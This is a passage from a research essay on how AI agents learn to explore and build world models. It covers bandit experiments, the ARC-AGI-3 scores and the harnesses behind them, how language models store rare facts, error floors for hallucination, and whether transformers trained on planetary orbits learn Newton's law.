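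Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their network's estimates behaved like random draws of this kind, varying with the details of the history it had read. As evidence, they show that its choices differed widely between trials at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. They acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, since a greedy agent with accurate beliefs would also try several machines. Suppose a machine's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The expected payment is then 0.5 for an untried machine and $(w+1)/(m+2)$ for one that has paid $w$ times in $m$ plays. If a machine loses on its first play, its expected payment falls to one third, so the agent tries another. The agent leaves any machine once its losses outnumber its wins, but it will not leave a machine that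 pays fairly well to see whether another pays better. If its first machine pays 60% of the time, it has a one in three chance of staying there for good, even if the next machine pays 90% of the time.

Similarly, in the grid, an agent that cares only about the current episode still has to look for the goal, and what it finds stays in its memory for the next episode. But once it knows one route, it has little reason to look for a shorter one unless it also cares about later episodes. This may be why ignoring later episodes lowered the score.

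The agents also did not have to discover the benefits of exploration themselves. Rentschler and Roberts trained them entirely on records of random actions, which showed the results of every machine after many different histories, and filled their memory with random play before each test. The experiment shows that training can produce exploratory behaviour without a bonus for it, but the researchers had already supplied exploration through the random actions.

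### Exploration by imitation

A training task with a horizon of one step can also produce exploration. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the best action in an environment from a record of someone's actions and rewards there. Training scored each prediction by log loss against the action that was actually best, and the network received no reward and never had to act during training.

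In half of the training environments the machine is good, so the best action is to play it. When the record is empty, the network therefore minimizes its training loss by giving "play" a probability of 50%. Among environments where the record shows one losing play, the machine is good in 20%, so the network should give "play" a probability of 20%. If engineers then let the network act by sampling from its predictions, it plays the machine exactly as often as a Thompson sampler would.

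Lee and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the network fits its training distribution perfectly, and whoever chose the recorded actions had no inside knowledge of the environment, the network acts exactly like *posterior sampling*, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. For those tasks, the proof requires a small change to the training method. In experiments with five slot machines, the network did about as well as the best hand-designed methods. It also learned to search a dark room for hidden goals, including goals in places it had not seen in training.

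Whether the network explores depends on how engineers use its predictions. If the software always took the most probable action, the network would never play the machine again after one loss. Sampling from the predicted probabilities lets it sometimes try the machine again while it is still uncertain, and learn from the result.

This is the clearest case of an agent that explores without a reason of its own. Training did not reward gathering information, and the network only had to predict one action at a time. But training required knowing the best action in every training environment. Lee and colleagues got about equally good results when they took these answers from other agents, which had done the exploring themselves over 1,000 episodes of practice in each environment.

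### When exploration costs reward

An agent that has to learn exploration from its own attempts can fail to learn it, even if exploring would increase its reward in the long run. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trace this failure to the order in which the agent learns. At the start of training, the agent cannot make good use of information, so exploring lowers its reward and brings little benefit. Training therefore teaches it to avoid exploring, and it never gathers the information it would need to learn how to use information.

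In the earlier example with four turns, trying the machine first gives up 0.10 and makes the remaining turns worth up to 0.152 more. An agent must obtain about two-thirds of that possible gain for the first play to be worthwhile. If it still chooses at random afterwards, it gains nothing, and training pushes it towards the sure payment.

Norman and Clune tested this with slot machines. One always paid 0.5, while the others paid 0 on average but could pay much more. They used RL², which trains an agent to maximize its total reward over a series of episodes, and gave each agent 100 plays. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to use only the guaranteed machine and scored 50, while Thompson sampling averaged 123. When the guaranteed machine paid 0 instead, so that trying the others lost no reward on average, RL² agents learned to explore well.

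Their solution, First-Explore, trains two policies. One tries to earn as much as possible in its own episode, and the other is rewarded only when its episode helps the first do better afterwards. After training, the engineers work out how many episodes of exploration to run before switching to the first policy. First-Explore scored an average of 128 on the slot machines. In a maze where 70% of the prizes were penalties, it earned 0.47 out of a possible 0.64, while agents trained by RL² and another method learned to spin on the spot and earned nothing.

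Rentschler and Roberts also trained on total reward, yet their agents explored. Two differences probably explain this. Their training data came from random play, so an agent's early reluctance to explore could not deprive it of information. Their three machines were also equally promising at the start, so an agent gave up little expected reward by trying a new one.

First-Explore overcomes the obstacle by training one policy solely to explore. Norman and Clune point out that this policy has no incentive to avoid harm while exploring. A robot cook trained this way might damage the kitchen while trying a recipe, because its penalties would barely affect how it explores.

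### Knowing how to explore and not doing it

Language models learn from text in which people describe experiments, so they might explore well without special training. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the prompt, they described a room with several buttons that gave different rewards, told the model to maximise its total reward, and listed its past choices and their results.

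With ten buttons and 50 turns, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the larger two tried between six and seven. They did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten turns, then mostly pressed the best button they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action earned little reward. The largest mostly didn't do this, but it still chose greedily.

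The models sometimes failed to explore even when they could work out which option to try. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest one to use a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores each option by an optimistic estimate of its value and so favours options the agent knows little about. The model identified the highest-scoring option 87% of the time, but in those cases it chose that option only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it chose the best-scoring option among those it had already tried.

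Here the agent has a reason to explore and can work out how, but does not explore, whereas the imitating network of Lee and colleagues explores without any such reason. So we cannot infer an agent's goals from how much it explores, or predict how much it will explore from its goals alone.

Further training increased exploration. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on many sets of buttons. The share of buttons it tried fell at first, then rose to about 12 percentage points above where it began. Adding a bonus for trying each new button raised the share from 50% to 70%. Supervised training on records of UCB's choices worked better still and brought the model roughly level with UCB. Making a model try every button once at the start also helped a great deal. The largest model then did almost as well as UCB, so it could use the information once it had it.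 These models were fairly small, and 50 turns is a short test when there are 20 buttons.

### Learning an unfamiliar world

Slot-machine tasks test whether an agent tries its options, but learning how an environment works takes more than that. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built 43 small grid worlds, each with its own rules. Participants could experiment in a world for as long as they liked, without reward, and restart it at any time. They then had to predict a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule had changed, or reach a target arrangement. "World model" here means knowledge of the results of actions.

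The study tested 517 people and five leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better in every world and on every kind of test. The comparison favours people somewhat, since the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt.

People and models differed most in how they experimented. People spent an eighth of their distinct actions restarting the world and another eighth doing nothing and watching. No model spent more than 7% on the two together, and Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, perhaps with one change. The models did this much less. They also often kept to a rule they had inferred even after noticing evidence against it.

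Warrier and colleagues think that people used restarts to test hypotheses, but have not shown that restarting caused the better scores. The instructions told the models what kind of test would follow, so the models had a reason to experiment. Their weakness was therefore in how they gathered and used evidence, at least with this experiment's prompts. The models were from 2025, and results on a similar test changed dramatically in 2026.

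### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The ARC Prize Foundation released that test in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of short games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and receives no explanation of the controls, the rules or how to win. A model's only instruction about its aim is "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

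The score depends on how many actions the player needs as well as whether it succeeds. If a typical successful person completes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1%. Different performances can produce the same total score. A model could reach about 63% either by completing every level with 26% more actions than people, or by playing efficiently but failing the last levels.

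An earlier preview of the benchmark penalized trial and error less. The preview ranked agents by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). A program could do well under those rules by systematically trying everything, whereas the later rules require an agent to learn a lot from each action.

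At release, the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, a figure quoted by Strands Agents, which makes software for running models as agents. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
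| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software around a model that shows it the game, keeps its history and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for all models and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condense the history when it gets too long.

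With that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when the models succeeded. It now thinks that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

### How much did the harness do?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued for a different harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

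OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support it. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than Astra's best score in the standard harness. TNW also warns against the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

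In the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, and most of that increase must come from the models rather than the harness. OpenAI's harness mainly adds memory and gives no guidance on which action to try. Rentschler and Roberts found that an agent with too little memory did no better than random play, however much its environment repeated. A low score in a harness that discards the model's reasoning could therefore mean that the model explored but could not keep what it had learned.

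Other harnesses supply more than memory. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The researchers had evidently put some of their own understanding into the harness. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its general-purpose harness, but this is the company's own figure.

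### A reason, a routine or curiosity

Suppose the harness supplies only memory, and the model chooses good experiments by itself. It might do so because it expects the results to help it win, because it is following a routine that worked in training, or because it wants to find things out for their own sake.

ARC-AGI-3 cannot distinguish between these explanations. Exploring helps the player win, so all three kinds of agent would explore at the start of a new game.

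We could tell them apart by changing what the information is worth. In the machine example, an agent that weighs the value of information plays the unknown machine when it has four turns but not when it has three. A Thompson sampler plays it half the time either way. An agent with a desire for knowledge might pay to learn the machine's type even after its last turn, when the answer could no longer earn it anything.

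A trained routine can also respond to the time left, as it did in Lange and Sprekeler's maze, so the test would have to use lengths or costs that were not in training. An agent that still adjusted correctly would probably be working out what the information was worth, while one that kept exploring at its usual rate would more likely be following a habit.

It would also help to leave out the instruction to win. The grid worlds of Warrier and colleagues come close, since participants earn no reward while experimenting, but they know a test will follow. If a model explored thoroughly without expecting a test or any later use for the results, that would be some evidence of either curiosity or a very general habit. Letting it choose between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which it could still learn from, would show whether it was seeking information or just keeping busy.

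Another possibility is that the model needs little exploration because it has already learned a good deal about such games. Astra's low number of actions fits this explanation as well as it fits skilful experimenting. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar objects, and the private ones deliberately differ from the public ones. But *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on many similar games, and suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which was not in the prompt.

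Astra's notes are better evidence that it worked out at least some rules during play. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, positions, controls and plans as it played. With access to a programming tool, it wrote a program to solve one maze game, extended it when guards and patrols appeared, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on the screen. This is a world model in the sense of knowing the results of actions, and Astra built at least part of it during the episode.

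Researchers could test how much of the exploration was deliberate with a game in which two rules fit everything the player has seen so far, and only one available action would distinguish them. If that action also moved the player slightly further from the goal, a greedy player would avoid it and a random one would rarely choose it. An agent that took the action when knowing the correct rule mattered for the next level, but skipped it when there was no next level, would be exploring deliberately.

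## Rare facts and rare tasks

An agent that does not explore has to rely on what training stored in its weights. Rare facts are less likely to be stored, because gradient descent barely moves a weight that helps on very few questions.

Suppose a fact comes up in one exam question per million, and learning it would raise the model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 99%. Learning the fact would cut the average loss by 0.0000046. Raising the probability from 80% to 81% on every question would cut the average loss about 2,700 times as much.

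The excess-loss theorem implies that an optimal encoding would still keep the rare fact, because keeping it lowers the loss, if only slightly. But the theorem sets no limit on how much an encoding can hold. Real networks have limited capacity, so common and rare tasks compete for it.

### Which features a small network keeps

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analysed this competition in a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Each task depends on its own set of *features*, which are independent properties of the input. Every input passes through one shared layer with room for only $N$ features, where $N$ is the network's *width*. A separate readout for each task then computes the answer.

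They prove that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the greatest *utility*,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples that come from task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of that task's $j$-th feature, meaning how much the loss on the task falls when the network has the feature. Because the features don't overlap, the average loss is the total utility of the features the network leaves out, so it is lowest when the network leaves out the least useful ones.

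Suppose one task makes up 95% of training and another makes up 5%. Each task has five features, with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The table shows which feature the best network gains as its width increases.

| Width | Feature gained | Utility | Loss left on the common task | Loss left on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.950 | 32% | 100% |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.238 | 15% | 100% |
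| 3 | Common task, third | 0.106 | 7% | 100% |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 | 3% | 32% |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.038 | 0% | 32% |
| 7 | Rare task, second | 0.013 | 0% | 15% |

A network of width four learns nothing about the rare task, although it could remove 97% of the loss on that task if trained on it alone. Its average loss across both tasks still falls by 92%, so the failure is hard to see in the average. If the rare task made up 3% of training instead of 5%, its first feature would have a utility of 0.03, and a network would need a width of at least six to learn it.

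More training does not change this order. When Huang and colleagues trained networks on 32 tasks of varying frequency, the loss on each task closely matched the prediction, and training for up to ten times as long brought no improvement.

The analysis assumes that tasks share no features. A rare question that needs only common features is much less of a problem, because the network can learn those features from other questions, as the exam model did with warfarin.

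### Learning and forgetting

The utility rule describes where training ends up, and the network of width four shows how it gets there. After a batch of examples from the rare task, gradient descent moves the weights towards the rare task's first feature and away from the common task's fourth. But the common task's feature has the higher utility (0.059 against 0.050), so later batches restore it. The network then has to start learning the rare task's feature again the next time that task appears.

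Huang and colleagues also show why a wider network escapes this cycle. The push that the common tasks exert on the weights is at most

$$2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the greatest utility of any common feature, and $\delta$ is the total utility of the common features that the network still lacks. If the network in the example has filled its whole width with common features, this limit is 1.29 at width one, 0.38 at width four and zero at width five. Once the common task has nothing left to correct, it stops moving the weights. A network of width five would then give up the common task's fifth feature, with a utility of 0.038, for the rare task's first.

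In another experiment, they withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide ones kept enough to improve from batch to batch.

They then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained versions of OLMo, an open family of models, on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. The models had between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. In one task, 100 randomly chosen tokens had a hidden order, and each example gave the result of comparing two of them. The other task was modular addition. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

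Larger models could learn the tasks when they appeared less often in training. They also did well on pairs of tokens that Huang and colleagues had kept out of training, so they had not only memorized answers. Models that learned the comparison task represented the hidden order along a single direction in their internal values. This is a small world model, in the sense of representing the current state, and the models built it from tasks only three tokens long. Whether they built it depended on their size and on how often the task appeared.

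Forgetting mattered here too. A model that received 100 examples every 100 batches did worse than one that received one example in every batch. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often pushed along the direction that the comparison task needed, while in a model with a billion parameters they were almost unrelated to that direction.

Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters, and they present their account as one of several reasons why size helps. They also note that showing a model more examples of a rare task may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger.

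### How often a fact has to appear

The examples in the invented comparison task are logically connected. If token A comes before B, and B before C, then A comes before C. Many facts have no such connection. Knowing a million birthdays does not help anyone work out another person's, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much such text a model needs. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten of these documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. (The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents they checked contained enough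 information to answer the question.)

People who could read the relevant text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell considerably on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and it did badly both times on those that had few.

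Other researchers have measured the effect of repetition with invented facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), models that saw each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that this falls to about 1 bit with 100 exposures. A birthday carries about 8.5 bits, so if a model with a billion parameters learned nothing else, it could store about 235 million birthdays after 1,000 exposures to each, or half as many after 100. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates, using a different method, that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

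Repeating facts cannot make a model memorise more than its capacity allows. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes small models trained on more facts about companies than they could hold. Even after 3,000 passes through the data, they had not memorised 95% of the facts.

### The floor set by facts seen once

Some facts appear in the training data once, and many more never appear. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this sets a minimum error rate for base models, strengthening an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The theorem concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where every possible answer is equally likely until someone states the right one.

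Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthdays appear only once. This share is the *singleton rate*. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, it is also roughly the chance that the next birthday question will concern someone whose birthday never appeared. The model knows nothing about that person's birthday, so any date it gives is almost certainly wrong. The model may remember every birthday it saw once, but the number of those birthdays still indicates how many others are missing from the training set.

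With a probability of at least 99%, the share of errors is at least

$$\text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $E$ is the number of wrong answers available, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term (not the $\delta$ of the previous formula) measures how badly calibrated the model is. Roughly, a calibrated model gives its more confident answers as much total probability as they have in the training data. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the model gets at least 18% of its answers wrong.

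The formula does not include the size of the model. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient method can come very close to the theorem's minimum.

This limit applies to calibrated models. Log loss pushes base models towards calibration, but later training can teach a model to admit ignorance more often than people do in its training text. A model that answered the questions it could and said "I don't know" to the rest would make no errors, but it still wouldn't know the missing birthdays.

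Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that doesn't. The researchers suggest telling the model to answer only if it is, say, 90% confident, and taking off nine points for each mistake.

### What current models know

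The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) warns that ordinary evaluations obscure how models handle rare knowledge. Several newer benchmarks measure this more directly.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on questions from several professional fields. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate at launch, at 39%. On the questions GPT-5 did not get right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining. The best accuracy has risen quickly since then. GPT-5.5 scored 57% on the benchmark's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, and Artificial Analysis later recorded 68% for Claude Fable 5.1.

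Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 facts that nobody could work out by reasoning. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing ability, with the last tier made up of questions that even the strongest reference model missed. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models of the same size did hardly any better, although small models have improved rapidly on reasoning tests. The best models answered 22% to 28% of the last tier correctly, which Li attributes partly to guesses and to questions placed in the wrong tier.

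A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from facts that a model has but cannot recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as *known* only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

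The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Rarity mainly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63% of the rarer ones and 85% of the popular ones.

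When reasoning-trained models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The facts were simple and needed no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has already stored.

### What a larger model can fix

Larger models store more facts. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as unencoded fell from 85% to 23%. Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because larger networks have room for features of lower utility and forget less between one appearance and the next.

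Extending the trend they saw in BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That now looks far too high. Li's largest estimate for any current model is about 5 trillion ($5 \times 10^{12}$) parameters, and such models can answer most questions about obscure Wikipedia pages. However, the tests differ, and developers have changed much more than model size since 2022.

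Increasing a model's size helps it store facts more than it helps it recall them. In the Gemma 3 family, facts that a model had encoded but could not recall were more common in larger models, because those models had stored so many more facts. Reasoning before answering or training on differently worded questions may improve recall more than adding parameters.

A larger model still cannot know an arbitrary fact that its training data lack. Tests based on Wikipedia cannot show how much of the gap comes from missing facts, because they cover only facts published in a prominent place. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) deliberately limits its questions about stored knowledge to such facts, so models have probably seen every answer. Li's last tier covers more obscure subjects, computer scientists whose work has few citations. Reasoning before answering helped in the middle tiers but not in this one.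 This suggests that the models had not stored most of those facts, since reasoning should have helped them recall some if they had.

More data would help only if it covered different facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that facts that were common or rare in one tended to be so in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another web collection would therefore mostly repeat what the model had already seen.

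### Looking it up

A system that can search for a fact does not need to have stored it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by search with each question, accuracy improved at every level of rarity, most of all on rare facts. The search method did slightly worse on rare facts than on common ones, but the drop was much smaller than for the models' own memory. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, reports near-perfect scores for models with tools. Without tools, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55% right.

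Search is less reliable when a question needs a longer answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test built on conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 made false claims in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of citations to nonexistent sources from 39% to 7%, but in 30% of cases the model still cited a real source that did not support the claim, because it had added details that the source did not contain.

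An agent that can search has a reason to do so when the expected gain from a better answer outweighs the delay. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. Searching leads to the right answer 98% of the time, and the delay subtracts 0.05 points. The agent should search whenever its chance of being right from memory is below 93%. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, it should search whenever that chance is below 97.5%. This holds even for a myopic agent, because the benefit arrives within the current episode.

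To apply this rule, the agent has to know how likely it is to be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 99% of the questions in *SimpleQA Verified* and got nearly half of them wrong. A model that rarely notices when it doesn't know something will probably skip many searches it needs, although the test does not measure whether a model would search if it could. Calderon and colleagues describe the same difficulty in deciding when to reason before answering. Even a model that notices its ignorance may not search, since Schmied and colleagues' largest model could usually identify the option worth exploring but rarely chose it.

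Training could teach the agent to search, because it often meets obscure facts even though each one is rare. If 10,000 facts each come up once in a million episodes, the agent meets one of them in 1% of its episodes. By the utility rule, a network with little capacity should learn to recognise unfamiliar subjects and search for them long before it stores any one of those facts. The signals needed to recognise unfamiliar subjects seem to exist, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal values help predict whether its answer is correct. But the training tasks have to let the agent search and reward it for better answers. If they only ask for answers from memory and never penalise wrong ones, training will favour guessing.

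## Conditions that training did not cover

A model lowers its training loss slightly by learning a rare fact, but not at all by learning what happens in conditions that never occur in training. It can therefore be nearly perfect on its training distribution and badly wrong outside it.

Suppose a network learns how strongly a star pulls on planets at distances of 1 and 2, where the pull is 1 and 0.25. The inverse-square law, $F = 1/r^2$, fits both values exactly, but so does the straight line $F = 1.75 - 0.75r$. At a distance of 3, the law gives a pull of 0.11, while the line gives −0.5, which would mean the star pushes the planet away. More training at the same two distances would never favour the law, because both formulas already have zero loss.

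Real training sets cover far more than two points, so how often this happens is an empirical question. Planetary orbits make a good test because they have two famous accounts. Kepler's ellipses describe where the planets go, and Newton's law of gravity predicts the same ellipses but also gives the force on each planet.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Each solar system had a star and up to ten planets, and the network learned to predict where each planet would be a week or six months later. On new solar systems, its average squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times lower than that from predicting that the planets would not move.

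The researchers then tested whether the network had a world model, in the sense of representing the current state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies). They fine-tuned it to predict forces, which follow directly from the state. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

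To find out what law the predictions followed, the researchers fine-tuned the network on thousands of other systems and applied *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not include distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that was given the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

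Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may be too strong, because symbolic regression always returns some formula. All five formulas described the same fine-tuned network, and if its predictions were erratic, five samples could easily give five different formulas. Either way, the network had not learned Newton's law.

### The inductive-bias probe

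An *inductive bias* is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive-bias probe*, which tests how a network generalises from a few examples of something new. Unlike a linear probe, it tests what information the network uses, not only what information it contains.

To apply it to a network trained on Othello games, they gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. Then they checked which labels it predicted for other sequences, and repeated the process with 100 sets of random labels. If the network generalises from the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. They scored each of these two properties on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is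 uninformative.

The Othello transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same two measures. The trained transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68 even in a much simpler world, a line of five positions with moves left and right.

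The network had still learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to identify which player had more tiles, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer trained from scratch.

It was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that an Othello network represents squares less accurately when they do not affect the next move. Those squares may matter later in the game, but the network can read the full list of moves again then, so it has less need to work out the whole board now.

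For orbits, the labels were random linear functions of the true state. The network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

### Could any network have found the masses?

Part of the failure on orbits may have been unavoidable. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its acceleration is the force divided by that mass, so a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path. A network trained only on trajectories therefore has almost no way to distinguish two solar systems that differ only in the mass of a planet, which makes the two systems nearly training-equivalent.

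Vafa and colleagues took precautions that reduce this problem. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from each test system. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. That network did no better, and symbolic regression gave a force that fell exponentially with distance. Unknown masses therefore do not seem to explain the whole failure.

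### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so their network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. In the network they released, the best linear readout of the tokens matched the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate distances cannot learn a law that depends on distance. In their smaller experiments, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

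This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have represented them precisely, perhaps in a form that a linear readout misses.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on unbinned coordinates. At first, small errors built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this. But the network still did not represent forces precisely when it could use 100 past positions.

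It did so when they cut its context to two positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives the next position approximately as

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_i}{|\mathbf{r}_i|^3}$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the planet's current position relative to the star, $M$ is the star's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A network that sees only $\mathbf{r}_i$ and $\mathbf{r}_{i-1}$ already has what it needs for the straight line, so the main thing left to compute is gravity. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

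| Past positions available | Linear readout of the force ($R^2$) | Linear readout of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

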